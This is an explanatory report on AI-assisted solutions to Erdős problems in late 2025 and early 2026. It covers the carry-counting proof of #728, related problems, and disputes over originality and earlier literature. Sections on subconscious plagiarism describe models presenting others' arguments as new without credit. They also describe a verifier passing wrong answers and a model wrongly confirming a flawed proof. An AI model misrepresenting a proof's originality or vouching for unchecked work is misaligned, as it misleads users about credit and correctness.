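Erdős proved in 1968 that if *a*!*b*! divides *n*! alone, which is a stricter condition, the gap *a*+*b*−*n* is at most a constant times log *n*. Counting factors of 2 is enough to prove this. The number of factors of 2 in *n*! is *n* minus the number of 1s in the binary form of *n*, and likewise for *a*! and *b*!. So *a*!*b*! can divide *n*! only if *a*+*b*−*n* is no more than the total number of 1s in the binary forms of *a* and *b*, which is at most about 2 log *n*/log 2.

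Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus posed #728 in a 1975 paper. In this problem, the factorial of the gap also appears on the right-hand side, which makes the divisibility easier to achieve, so a larger gap might be possible.

The listed wording allowed a trivial answer. If *a* and *b* both equal *n*, the gap is *n*, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log *n*, and both sides are *n*! times *n*!. *Erdős Problem 728*, the entry in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, notes this flaw and avoids it by requiring the gap to lie between two multiples of log *n*. Another fix is to require *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by a fixed proportion.

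The theorem that Sothanaphan wrote up includes both restrictions. Choose any positive constants *c*₁ < *c*₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then infinitely many triples satisfy all of these conditions:

- *a* and *b* both lie between ε*n* and (1−ε)*n*
- *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a*+*b*−*n*)!
- the gap lies between *c*₁ log *n* and *c*₂ log *n*.

Since *c*₁ can be as large as one likes, the logarithmic limit of 1968 no longer holds once the extra factorial is there.

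Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem, and that the website's community had only in the previous few months reconstructed what he probably meant. He thought this helped explain why nobody had published a solution. The version the AI solved was only months old, so the 1975 date makes the problem look more resistant than it was.

### From factorials to carries

The proof looks only at triples of a special form. Choose whole numbers *m* and *k*, and set

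*n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m*, *a* = *m* + *k*.

The gap is then *k*. The binomial coefficient C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* objects from *x*, which equals *x*!/(*y*!(*x*−*y*)!). Cancelling factorials shows that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a*+*b*−*n*)! exactly when C(*m*+*k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). The task is now to find an *m* for which this happens while *k* is a chosen multiple of log *m*.

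One number divides another if every prime appears at least as often in the second number's factorization as in the first's. By Kummer's theorem, a nineteenth-century result, the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, doubling 62 in base 10 produces one carry, because 6 + 6 is more than 9.

Two small cases with *k* = 2 show the effect:

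| | *m* = 4 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| C(*m*+2, 2) | 15 = 3 × 5 | 21 = 3 × 7 |
| C(2*m*, *m*) | 70 = 2 × 5 × 7 | 252 = 2² × 3² × 7 |
| *m* in base 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Carries when doubling in base 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Does the first number divide the second? | No | Yes |

For *m* = 4, divisibility fails because of the prime 3. Doubling 11 in base 3 gives 22 with no carry, so 3 does not divide 70, but it does divide 15. For *m* = 5, doubling 12 in base 3 gives 101 with two carries, so 252 has two factors of 3, while 21 has only one. In the original problem, *m* = 5 corresponds to *n* = 10, *a* = 7 and *b* = 5, and 7!5! divides 10!2! with quotient 12.

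The other half of the task is to count the factors of *p* in C(*m*+*k*, *k*), which equals (*m*+1)(*m*+2)…(*m*+*k*) divided by *k*!. Any *k* consecutive whole numbers contain either the same number of multiples of *p* as the numbers from 1 to *k*, or one more. The same holds for multiples of *p*², *p*³ and so on. Dividing by *k*! therefore cancels every factor of *p* except these possible extras, at most one for each power of *p* that divides some number in the run.

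So it is enough to check, for each prime *p*, that doubling *m* in base *p* produces at least *J* carries, where *p*^*J* is the highest power of *p* dividing any of the numbers from *m*+1 to *m*+*k*.

### Large primes

For primes greater than 2*k*, the condition holds automatically. Suppose *p*^*J* divides *m*+*i*, where *i* is at most *k*. Then *m* is *i* less than a multiple of *p*^*J*, so its last *J* digits in base *p* are all *p*−1 except the final one, which is *p*−*i*. Similarly, in base 10, a number two less than a multiple of 1,000 ends in 998. Since *i* is less than *p*/2, all *J* digits are more than half of *p*, so each one produces a carry when *m* is doubled.

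The prime 7 in the example above is of this kind. It is greater than 2*k* = 4 and divides *m*+2 = 7, so *m* = 5, a single digit in base 7, must produce a carry. The prime 3 is less than 4, so a carry is not guaranteed, and at *m* = 4 none occurs.

### Small primes

Only the primes up to 2*k* remain. No simple formula for *m* deals with all of them at once, so the proof shows by counting that a suitable *m* exists. It takes a large number *M*, sets *k* to a constant *c* times log *M*, rounded down, and considers the whole numbers *m* from *M* to 2*M*. For each small prime, the proof rules out two groups of *m*.

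One group consists of numbers that produce too few carries. In base *p*, *m* has about log *M*/log *p* digits, and any digit of at least *p*/2 produces a carry regardless of the digits to its right. Half of the possible digits are that large when *p* = 2, a third when *p* = 3, and between a third and a half for larger primes. The proof examines only the lowest nine-tenths or so of the digits, because every combination of them occurs almost equally often between *M* and 2*M*, so these digits behave like independent rolls of a fair *p*-sided die.

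If the expected number of large digits is μ, Chernoff's inequality, a standard estimate, shows that the chance of getting fewer than half that many is at most about e^(−μ/8). Since *p* is at most 2*k*, and *k* is only a multiple of log *M*, μ is at least of order log *M*/log log *M*. This makes e^(−μ/8) so small that its sum over all the small primes is still a negligible share of the numbers.

The other group consists of numbers *m* with a "spike" just after them, meaning that one of *m*+1 to *m*+*k* is divisible by an unusually high power of *p*. The highest power of *p* dividing any of *k* consecutive numbers is typically about the size of *k*. The proof allows the exponent to exceed its typical value by about 10 log log *M*. For a bigger spike, *m*+*i* would have to be a multiple of a very large power of *p* for some *i* from 1 to *k*, which is true of few *m*.

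Once *M* is large enough, the two groups together contain fewer than all the numbers from *M* to 2*M*, so at least one *m* lies outside both groups for every small prime at once. This *m* produces on the order of log *M*/log log *M* carries but needs only on the order of log log *M*. If *M* has 1,000 digits, these two expressions are about 300 and 8. The constants in the proof mean that *M* must be larger before the argument works, but the first expression eventually exceeds the second whatever the constants are.

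This *m* solves the problem, with a gap of about *c* log *n*, and larger values of *M* give infinitely many more solutions. The proof does not compute any of them. Terence Tao noticed that the counting argument also allows much larger gaps. It works for gaps up to exp(*d*√(log *n*)) for some small constant *d*, a bound that eventually exceeds every multiple of log *n*.

The ingredients are all standard, and GPT-5.2 Pro contributed a way to combine them for this question. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained Kummer's theorem, so Aristotle could cite it without proving it.

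### 4 to 6 January 2026

Barreto and Liam Price had become friends on a Discord server about AI in the summer of 2025. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they began by picking open problems at random from Bloom's site and giving them to a free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

They soon learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that their solution was "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". This worked, but it didn't show whether a problem was still unsolved. After the embarrassment over #333 at Christmas, Barreto asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully and admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice".

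On 4 January, Barreto announced a proof for #728. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Aristotle corrected some minor errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument while translating it into Lean. Lean accepted the proof, but the website's statement of the problem was still vague, and it was unclear whether Erdős had intended Barreto's version. Forum members discussed what the question ought to be and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

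On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to cover the version that the forum had settled on. The model answered yes, and Barreto gave the new argument to Aristotle, which produced a formal proof on 6 January. Accounts that date the solution to 4 January therefore refer to the partial result.

Around this time, some people believed that the second argument relied on a forum member's mathematical observation, which would have made the solution joint work. Barreto explained that he had not given the model any such observation, and Tao vouched that the solution was autonomous. Sothanaphan credits Tao's support with helping to settle the matter.

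Tao was slightly more cautious than the forum. He described the solution as obtained "more or less autonomous[ly]", "after some feedback from an initial attempt". The qualification is fair, because people had told Barreto that the first theorem was not the right one and had worked out what the right one was. Since the problem's main defect was its wording, clarifying the question was a real contribution, but the ideas in the proof still came from the AI.

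The remaining doubt was whether the result was already in print. The forum member KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that an AI was thought to have solved first. This time KoishiChan found closely related work, but nothing that settled #728.

### Pomerance's earlier method

Erdős himself had posed a related problem in the Swiss journal *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968. The published solutions show that for almost all *m*, the product (*m*+1)…(*m*+*k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) when *k* is a sufficiently small constant times log *m*. Here "almost all" means that the share of exceptions among the whole numbers up to a given limit shrinks to zero as the limit grows. Since C(*m*+*k*, *k*) is that product divided by *k*!, it also divides C(2*m*, *m*). The result for small multiples of log *n* could therefore already be obtained from published work, and the AI's theorem extends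 it to arbitrarily large multiples.

*Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance of Dartmouth College, is closer in method to the AI's proof. Pomerance proved that for each fixed *k*, *m*+*k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m*. Like the AI's proof, his uses Kummer's theorem and the fact that the digits of a typical number look random. He also left it as an exercise to show that the whole product (*m*+1)…(*m*+*k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m*. In both results *k* stays fixed as *m* grows, but in #728 *k* has to grow too.

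Forum members asked Pomerance about the new proof. On 11 January he replied that a similar result should follow from his own method together with one more lemma. That lemma was identical to the step in the AI's proof where *k*! cancels everything except the extras. He worked out the details in a short note, *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2026), which contains two theorems that hold for almost all *m*:

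- The product (*m*+1)…(*m*+*k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for every *k* up to η log *m*, where η is any constant below 1/log 4, or about 0.72.
- C(*m*+*k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for every *k* up to exp(0.8√(log *m*)).

The prime 2 explains the difference between them. A product of *k* consecutive numbers contains about *k* factors of 2. The number of 2s in C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of 1s in the binary form of *m*, which for a typical *m* is half the number of binary digits, or about 0.72 log *m*, so *k* cannot exceed that. In C(*m*+*k*, *k*), dividing by *k*! removes nearly all the 2s from the product, so the limit on *k* is much higher. For an *m* with 1,000 digits, the two bounds are about 1,660 and about 50 million billion.

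Pomerance's second theorem covers every multiple of log *m*, so it solves #728 too. Its proof excludes the same two groups of numbers, those with too few carries and those with a high prime power nearby. An expert with the right method could evidently have solved the problem quickly once asked. However, the AI's proof was the first to address #728 itself. Pomerance's 2015 paper does not contain the solution, and he wrote his note after seeing the AI's result.

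This makes #728 different from #333, which Erdős had solved himself, but the proof isn't a new kind of mathematics. Tao described it as consistent with other recent cases in which AI used existing methods to resolve Erdős problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, likewise counted some of Price and Barreto's first solutions as reworkings of techniques from the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned the method from Pomerance's paper or one like it, but the similarity of the proofs can't show whether it did, because much the same argument would occur to anyone who started from Kummer's theorem.

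### Problems #729 and #401

AI systems solved #729 on 10 January and #401 on 11 January, again autonomously. Barreto and a forum member called Leeham obtained both solutions with ChatGPT. People then noticed that small changes to the proof of #728 would solve these problems as well, and Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three.

Problem #728 needs only that each prime appears at least as often in the factorization of C(2*m*, *m*) as in that of C(*m*+*k*, *k*). The proof gives more carries than this requires, and the general theorem gives a lower bound on the surplus. For almost all *m* and every *k* up to exp(α√(log *m*)), each prime *p* up to 2*k* appears at least β log *m*/log *p* more times in C(2*m*, *m*) than in C(*m*+*k*, *k*), where α and β are fixed positive constants. Primes above 2*k* appear at least as often in C(2*m*, *m*) as in C(*m*+*k*, *k*).

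Problem #729 returns to the condition of 1968, that *a*!*b*! should divide *n*!, but ignores what happens at small primes. The aim is to achieve a gap of *c* log *n* for any constant *c*, when the size of the primes one may ignore depends only on *c*. Without *k*! on the right-hand side, the surplus has to make up for the factors of *p* that *k*! used to supply. There are at most *k*/(*p*−1) of them, or about *c* log *m*/(*p*−1). The surplus is large enough if

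*c*/(*p*−1) ≤ β/log *p*.

Since *p*−1 grows much faster than log *p*, this holds for every prime beyond some threshold that depends only on *c*. Primes above 2*k* do not divide *k*!, so they cause no difficulty.

*A New Short Proof of Erdős Problem 401 by Complex Variable Analysis* states #401 with an explicit allowance for small primes, requiring *a*!*b*! to divide *n*! multiplied by the *n*th power of each of the first *r* primes. The question is whether the gap can exceed *f*(*r*) log *n* for infinitely many *n*, where *f*(*r*) grows without limit as *r* does.

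The examples from #729 also work here. At each of the first *r* primes, *n*! falls short by at most a multiple of log *n*, and the extra factor supplies *n* copies of the prime, which is far more than enough. The surplus covers the later primes, provided *r* is large enough that the first *r* primes reach the threshold for *c*. As *r* increases, one can use larger values of *c*, so *f*(*r*) can grow without limit.

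Problems #728, #729 and #401 count as three solved problems, but they are weaker evidence of what the AI could do than three unrelated solutions would be, because they all come from one argument about carries.

### Rewriting the proof

The result on 6 January was Lean code, which was good evidence that the proof was correct but hard for a mathematician to learn from. Boris Alexeev, another forum member, ran Aristotle on its own proof the same day and got a simpler one. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable argument. He acknowledges that "a large fraction of the words were penned by ChatGPT", but he substantially rewrote parts of the text. He also checked everything by hand, to roughly the standard he would apply to his own work before sending it to a journal.

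Tao was more interested in the "emerging AI-powered capability to rapidly write and rewrite expositions" than in the solution. Several people had used different AI tools to put the formal proof into words, fill in gaps and relate it to earlier research. According to The Decoder, Tao judged an early version of the text "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", though clear enough to convey the main ideas. After a few more rounds of revision, he thought it was close to an acceptable standard for a research paper.

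Writing even one readable paper normally takes a long time. Once a draft exists, authors tend to make only local changes, because reorganizing the whole argument is laborious and can introduce mistakes. Tao thought that AI could make such rewriting easy, with formal proofs to guard against errors. He imagined one official paper accompanied by many looser versions for different readers, though he still preferred people to write the most important parts of the official one.

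By 27 January, Sothanaphan had expanded his write-up to include a comparison with Pomerance's note, the general theorem and an appendix with sharper constants. He derived the appendix in a conversation with ChatGPT, which also drafted it, and then edited and checked the draft.

The appendix introduces a new way to count carries. The original proof counted only digits large enough to produce a carry on their own. In base 3, that means only the digit 2, or a third of all digits. But a 1 also produces a carry if one arrives from the digit to its right, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Pomerance had improved the count for this prime by looking at blocks of three digits, which gives an average of 34/81, or about 0.42 carries per digit. He remarked that it should be possible to show that the true proportion is one half for all the small primes he needed. The appendix follows each carry from one digit to the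 next and proves that a typical *m* produces carries at nearly half of its digits or more. With this change, the constants in the AI-assisted write-up match the best ones in Pomerance's note.

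## The other January 2026 solutions and the search for earlier proofs

Forum members looked for an earlier solution to #728 and found none, but they did find earlier solutions to several of the other problems AI solved in December and January, sometimes within hours. A claim that an AI has solved an Erdős problem involves three separate questions: whether the proof is correct, whether the AI found it without mathematical help, and whether the result is new. Terence Tao commented on each at different times, but press reports tended not to distinguish them.

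### Two claims from December

Problem #333, which Kevin Barreto and Liam Price thought they had solved at Christmas, is about a set *A* of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that its share of the numbers up to *N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows. The aim is to find a set *B* such that every element of *A* is a sum of two elements of *B*. If *B* has *s* elements up to *N*, they have only about *s*²/2 sums, so writing every number up to *N* as such a sum takes at least about √(2*N*) elements. Since *A* has density zero, one might hope that far fewer than √*N* elements would be enough for *A*.

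The answer is no, by a counting argument. There are at most about *N*^*s* sets *B* with *s* elements up to *N*. If *s* is at most √*N*/2, each *B* has at most *N*/4 sums, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen numbers up to *N* all lie among them is at most 1 in 4^*n*. With *n* around *N*^0.6, 4^*n* is far larger than *N*^*s*, so for almost every set *A* of *n* numbers, no *B* with at most √*N*/2 elements has sums that include all of *A*. Combining such sets *A* for a rapidly growing sequence of values of *N* gives a single counterexample of density zero.

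Erdős and Donald Newman had published the necessary theorem in 1977, three years before Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the question. KoishiChan, the forum member who pointed this out, was responding on behalf of Feng and colleagues. Their agent Aletheia had found the 1977 paper in early December, but the team was still checking Aletheia's results and had not announced any.

The other December claim, for #897, concerned additive functions, which satisfy *f*(*ab*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) whenever *a* and *b* have no common factor. Erdős asked whether an additive function that is very large at some prime powers must also make very large jumps between some consecutive whole numbers. Feng and colleagues left #897 out of their table of autonomous AI solutions, which excludes rediscoveries and solutions found in the literature.

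### Problem #397 and a Chinese olympiad question

The central binomial coefficients are the numbers C(2*m*, *m*), which begin 2, 6, 20, 70, 252. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal without using any of them twice. Neel Somani gave the question to GPT-5.2 Pro, which ran for about 15 minutes, according to Delante's *GPT-5.2 Solves Erdős Problems* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog.

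The model found an infinite family of solutions. Write T(*m*) for C(2*m*, *m*), choose any whole number *a* from 2 upwards, and set *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1. Then

T(*a*) · T(2*a*+2) · T(*c*) = T(*a*+1) · T(2*a*) · T(*c*+1).

For *a* = 2, *c* is 49, and the equation becomes 6 × 924 × T(49) = 20 × 70 × T(50). The numbers multiply to 5,544 on the left and 1,400 on the right, a ratio of 3.96. T(*x*) is always 4 − 2/*x* times T(*x*−1), so T(50) is 3.96 times T(49), and the two sides are equal.

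The same thing happens for every *a*. The small numbers leave a factor of 4 − 1/(2*a*+1)², which equals 4 − 2/*x* when *x* = 2(2*a*+1)² = *c* + 1. The case *a* = 1 fails only because T(2) would appear twice on the right.

A reader can check all this with school algebra, and Somani also had a Lean proof from Aristotle, so the doubt was about whether the answer was new, not whether it was correct. Someone had already asked about such products on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and Noam Elkies of Harvard University had replied with another way to construct solutions, according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*. In *Problem #397*, a copy of the website's page from 14 January, Thomas Bloom still credits Somani with the answer. He adds that he believes Elkies's method can produce infinitely many solutions, though this was not yet clear.

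A closer match then turned up in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues called the third problem from the test's first day "essentially identical". One person discussing the problem online had complained that it was too easy.

In its December run, Aletheia had also found Somani's identity, written with *k* in place of *a* + 1. Feng and colleagues could have proved this from their internal logs but were content not to claim priority. They concluded that solving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality", depending on the problem.

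Delante's post of 19 January nevertheless presented the result as an original solution that Lean had verified, and contrasted it with cases in which AI had found a forgotten paper. Lean had verified that the identity was correct, but not that it was new.

### Problem #205

In 1934 Romanoff proved that a positive share of all whole numbers are the sum of a power of 2 and a prime. Erdős later showed that a positive share of the odd numbers are not. Problem #205 replaces the prime with a number *m* that has fewer than log log *m* prime factors, counting repeats. The question is whether every sufficiently large *n* can be written as 2^*k* + *m*. A typical *m* has about log log *m* prime factors, so the condition is not very strict, and almost all *n* can be written this way.

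Barreto and the forum member Leeham used ChatGPT and Aristotle to prove that the answer is no. According to *Problem #205*, another copy of a page from 14 January, they showed that for infinitely many *n*, every number *n* − 2^*k* has at least a constant times √(log *n*/log log *n*) prime factors. This bound grows much faster than log log *n*.

A bound of this size has a short proof. If *n* is a multiple of 2^*J* for some number *J*, then so is *n* − 2^*k* whenever *k* is at least *J*, which gives it at least *J* factors of 2. For each of the *J* smaller values of *k*, we can pick a different odd prime *p* and require *n* to leave the same remainder as 2^*k* when divided by *p*^*J*, so that *n* − 2^*k* has at least *J* factors of *p*. By the Chinese remainder theorem, some *n* meets all these requirements. Its logarithm is about *J*² log *J*, so *J* is about √(log *n*/log log *n*), up to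 a constant.

Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, think the AI's solution resembles a heuristic argument Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's public comment thread. The model could have read that argument, though the resemblance does not prove that it did. Nobody seems to have published a full solution earlier, but van Doorn may deserve some of the credit for the idea.

### Problem #281

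A congruence class consists of all the integers that leave a given remainder when divided by a given number, the modulus. For example, 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on belong to the class of remainder 1 modulo 3. Problem #281 starts with an infinite list of moduli. One picks a class for each modulus and crosses out every integer in those classes. Suppose the remaining integers have density zero whichever classes one picks. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any share ε > 0, there is then a number *k* such that the first *k* moduli leave less than ε of the integers. The same *k* has to work for every choice of classes.

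Somani got a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro after about 41 minutes. The main difficulty is that the share of integers left after finitely many steps need not approach the share left after infinitely many. For example, we can list the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, ... and cross out every integer congruent to the first modulo 4, then to the second modulo 16, then to the third modulo 64, and so on. Every integer is eventually crossed out, but the first class contains only a quarter of the integers and each later class is a quarter as dense as the one before, so at least two thirds of the integers remain after any finite number of steps.

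The AI's proof gets around this with ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that repeat the same step. It supposes that for some choice of classes, the share of integers left over never falls below a positive number δ. It then shifts all the classes together by a random amount (strictly, by a random remainder for each modulus, with the remainders consistent with one another). This doesn't change the share left after any finite number of steps. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, for almost every shift, the share left at the end equals the limit of the shares left along the way. Some shifted choice therefore permanently leaves at least δ of the integers. That contradicts the assumption that every choice leaves density zero, so the share left must fall to zero for each choice.

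The remaining step is to find a single *k* that works for every choice of classes. The possible choices form a compact space, and the share left after *k* steps is a continuous function on that space that never increases as *k* grows. Since the share tends to zero for each choice, Dini's theorem implies that it does so uniformly, so some *k* brings it below ε for all choices at once.

Tao read the proof and was more impressed by "the avoidance of errors" than by the method. He thought earlier language models would almost certainly have made a mistake in exchanging limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek did make that mistake in its proof of the same problem, assuming that the share left at the end must equal the limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus then wrongly confirmed that the two proofs were equivalent.

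Tao listed #281 in the register as an AI solution without a known precedent and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far. Soon afterwards, KoishiChan found that the result followed from two older theorems.

One is due to the mathematician C. A. Rogers. For a finite list of moduli, crossing out the multiples of each modulus leaves at least as many integers as any other choice of residue classes, because the multiples overlap the most. With moduli 2 and 4, for example, crossing out the multiples removes half of the integers, since every multiple of 4 is even. Crossing out the even numbers and the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 removes three quarters.

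The other theorem appeared in a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős. It implies that if the integers divisible by at least one modulus on an infinite list have density 1, then the share of integers divisible by at least one of the first *k* moduli approaches 1 as *k* grows.

The assumption in #281 covers every choice of classes, including the multiples, so the integers that are not multiples of any modulus have density zero. By Davenport and Erdős's theorem, the share of integers not divisible by any of the first *k* moduli is then below ε for some *k*. By Rogers's theorem, no other choice of classes leaves a larger share uncovered, so the same *k* works for every choice, which solves the problem.

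The missing result was Rogers's theorem. According to Wikipedia's article *Rogers sieving theorem*, it was for many years a folk theorem, known to specialists but poorly documented. It appears in Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth's 1966 book *Sequences*. In a blog post on 19 January, Tao suggested that even Erdős had not known of it when he posed the problem.

Tao moved #281 to the list of AI solutions with earlier literature, but noted that the new proof was "rather different" from the old one. He thought that a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory could have solved the problem. The people who had looked at it were mostly experts in other methods, and Erdős and Graham would not instinctively have used ergodic theory.

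The Decoder quoted both of Tao's phrases in a short report. It said that earlier proofs might have influenced the model, but did not mention that the problem could be solved with a theorem from 1936. By then Tao thought the AI had found a correct and different proof of a result that already followed from the literature.

### Problem #543

Problem #543 is about how many random numbers it takes to produce every possible sum. In the prime case, we choose *k* different remainders at random modulo a prime *p* and add up each of the 2^*k* subsets. To get all *p* remainders as sums, 2^*k* must be at least *p*, so *k* must be at least log₂ *p*. The problem is to find how many more are needed for an even chance of getting every remainder. The full problem allows any finite abelian group, meaning a finite system whose addition behaves like ordinary addition, but a counterexample with primes is enough.

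In 1965 Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that about log₂ log *p* extra numbers are enough. If the sums were independent random draws, about this many would be needed, because collecting all of *p* equally likely items takes about *p* log *p* draws. Erdős conjectured in 1973 that the number of extras must grow at the rate of log log *p*, though perhaps with a smaller constant. The question on Bloom's website is instead whether a slower rate would be enough, so a negative answer confirms the conjecture.

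*An Erdős Problem on Random Subset Sums in Finite Abelian Groups* (2026) describes how Ma and Tang got that answer from ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. They asked it for a counterexample, and it returned one with a proof. They then asked a separate chat to check the proof, and it reported a serious gap. When they asked the second chat to repair the argument, it produced a version that worked. Quanyu Tang recorded the progress on the forum on 21 and 23 January.

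The AI's proof showed only that a smaller rate is not enough. Ma and Tang strengthened several steps to get an explicit bound, which is half of Erdős and Rényi's figure. Their proof counts the remainders that no subset produces. If each remainder arises from λ subsets on average, the chance of missing a given one is about e^(−λ), as it would be for independent draws. With fewer extra numbers than the bound, λ is much smaller than log *p*, so the expected number of missed remainders, *p*e^(−λ), is very large. Missing one remainder is also nearly independent of missing another, so the actual number is very unlikely to be zero. Most of the proof shows that overlaps between subsets do not invalidate these estimates.

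In the first version of the paper, Ma and Tang wrote that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro had generated the original proof "autonomously". In a later version, they described an AI assistant only as "an exploratory aid at an early stage" and referred readers to the first version for a fuller history. The mathematical claim did not change, but someone who reads only the later version would not learn that the AI had produced the first complete proof.

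They chose the problem, asked for a counterexample rather than a proof, and decided to have the answer checked. None of this supplied a mathematical idea, so "autonomous" reasonably describes the first proof, but not the paper's final theorem.

### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that an AI reproduces a proof from its training data without crediting the source. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings without recording which text each idea came from. A model can therefore present someone else's argument as new, and the user has no easy way of knowing. This may have happened with the coding-theory proof that turned out to match Noga Alon's.

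Reasoning logs provide part of the answer. They contain the text a model generated while working on a problem and show which sources it consulted. When Aletheia had apparently rediscovered an earlier solution, Feng and colleagues searched its logs for that solution. One such case was #659, about arranging points so that there are few different distances between them overall but at least three among any four of them. Adam Sheffer had described essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, though he did not deal with every case. The logs showed that Aletheia had not opened the post, but they cannot rule out that the post, or something based on it, was in the training data.

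Aletheia's solution to Problem #1089 is more suspicious. The problem concerns how many points in *d*-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least *n* different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American credited Gemini with finding that remark, but according to Feng and colleagues, their human experts found it after Aletheia had produced a solution. Aletheia's log shows no access to the 1981 paper but contains repeated mentions of its 1983 sequel, which has a very similar title and list of authors. Feng and colleagues consider the solution a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism, although it technically meets their definition of an independent rediscovery.

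The proof itself is sometimes better evidence than the log. GPT-5.2 Pro probably did not copy its solution to #281 from the known literature, because the method is different. For #397, models from two rival companies produced the same identity. They could have learned it from discussions of the Chinese test or found it by looking for the simplest way to balance the factors.

Mathematicians rarely find that their new results are already in print, but this happened often with the AI solutions. Feng and colleagues think this is because the solutions are so simple that they would not have attracted attention if a person had found them. They find it "highly plausible" that people had also discovered all the remaining AI solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems.

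This explains #397 and #1089 well, but #281 less so, because nobody seems to have written down its solution before. The two theorems needed for it were in print, but one was so obscure that nobody noticed the connection. The broader claim about unpublished discoveries is also nearly impossible to test.

### How many original proofs survive

Howlett's count of "at least two" original proofs is consistent with the eight autonomous resolutions in Feng and colleagues' table, but both figures depend on how much a proof can rely on earlier work and still be counted. The table below compares the eight resolutions.

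| Problem | Related human work | Earlier solution found? |
|---|---|---|
| #205 | Van Doorn's heuristic argument on the forum | No |
| #281 | Davenport and Erdős's theorem, combined with Rogers's | Yes |
| #401, #728, #729 | Pomerance's method | No |
| #543 | Erdős and Rényi's upper bound | No |
| #652 | Published results that imply the answer immediately | No |
| #1051 | Partial results on closely related problems | No |

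Problem #281 should not have been in Feng and colleagues' table, which excludes rediscoveries, because elsewhere in the paper they list it among the results that turned out to be redundant with the literature. That leaves seven problems but only five separate proofs, since #401, #728 and #729 share one argument.

A stricter standard would also exclude proofs that closely follow a person's argument or need only a short step from a published theorem. That would remove #205, the three factorial problems and #652, leaving #543 and #1051. This count matches Howlett's "at least two", but he may have had other problems in mind. Even these two solutions have some precedent. The proof of #543 uses standard probabilistic methods, and Nat Sothanaphan has written a note on how the problem relates to the literature. Feng and colleagues could not identify a human argument that had directly inspired the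 solution to #1051, but that solution also uses a classical idea.

Later assessments have been less favorable than the January headlines. In April, Scientific American wrote that many AI solutions had "turned out to be less original than they appeared". Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, written in November, reports that mathematicians generally regard the January results as low-hanging fruit. Liu describes #397, for example, as already solved by people, and #728 as open but minor. Liu also credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions, whereas Feng and colleagues had originally counted five, three of them partial.

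## Trials that report failures as well as successes

Most of the solutions described so far became known because somebody announced them. People who gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem and got nothing useful rarely reported it, so the announcements cannot show how often the tools succeed. Eight solutions from ten attempts would be a far better result than eight from 10,000.

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao described a reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also noted that announcements often omit the computing cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take up his argument about reporting bias and describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They add that nobody had systematically compared different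 models on the same problems.

A few trials fill some of these gaps because the people running them set the list of problems in advance or recorded what went wrong.

### Aletheia's run on 700 open problems

In its eight-day run in December 2025, Aletheia returned a candidate answer for 212 of the 700 open problems and nothing for the other 488. Mathematicians went through the answers and shortlisted 27 for closer study. In the final grading by Feng and colleagues, the 212 consisted of:

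- 137 wrong answers
- 50 answers that were technically correct but missed the intended question
- 13 correct answers to the intended question
- 12 answers with no definite grade.

Aletheia's verifier had passed all of these, so it had missed serious mistakes in more than two thirds of the 200 answers with a definite grade. The 50 technically correct answers show that a valid argument can be worthless if the problem's listed wording has a loophole, as #728's did. For every useful answer, the mathematicians had to review about 14 others that were wrong or did not address the intended problem.

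The 13 useful answers were of several kinds, and Feng and colleagues changed the classification of one of them, #935, on 5 February 2026.

| Outcome | As first published | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous solution | #652, #1051 | #652, #1051 |
| Partial autonomous solution | #654, #935, #1040 | #654, #1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | #397, #659, #1089 | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
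| Literature identification | Five problems, including #333 | The same five |

The revision note and the abstract give the new number of autonomous solutions as five. But there were five before the revision, so moving #935 leaves four. Liu and *LeanMarathon* (2026) both give four.

Problem #1089 belongs with the rediscoveries, not the literature identifications, because Aletheia had solved it before people found the 1981 remark.

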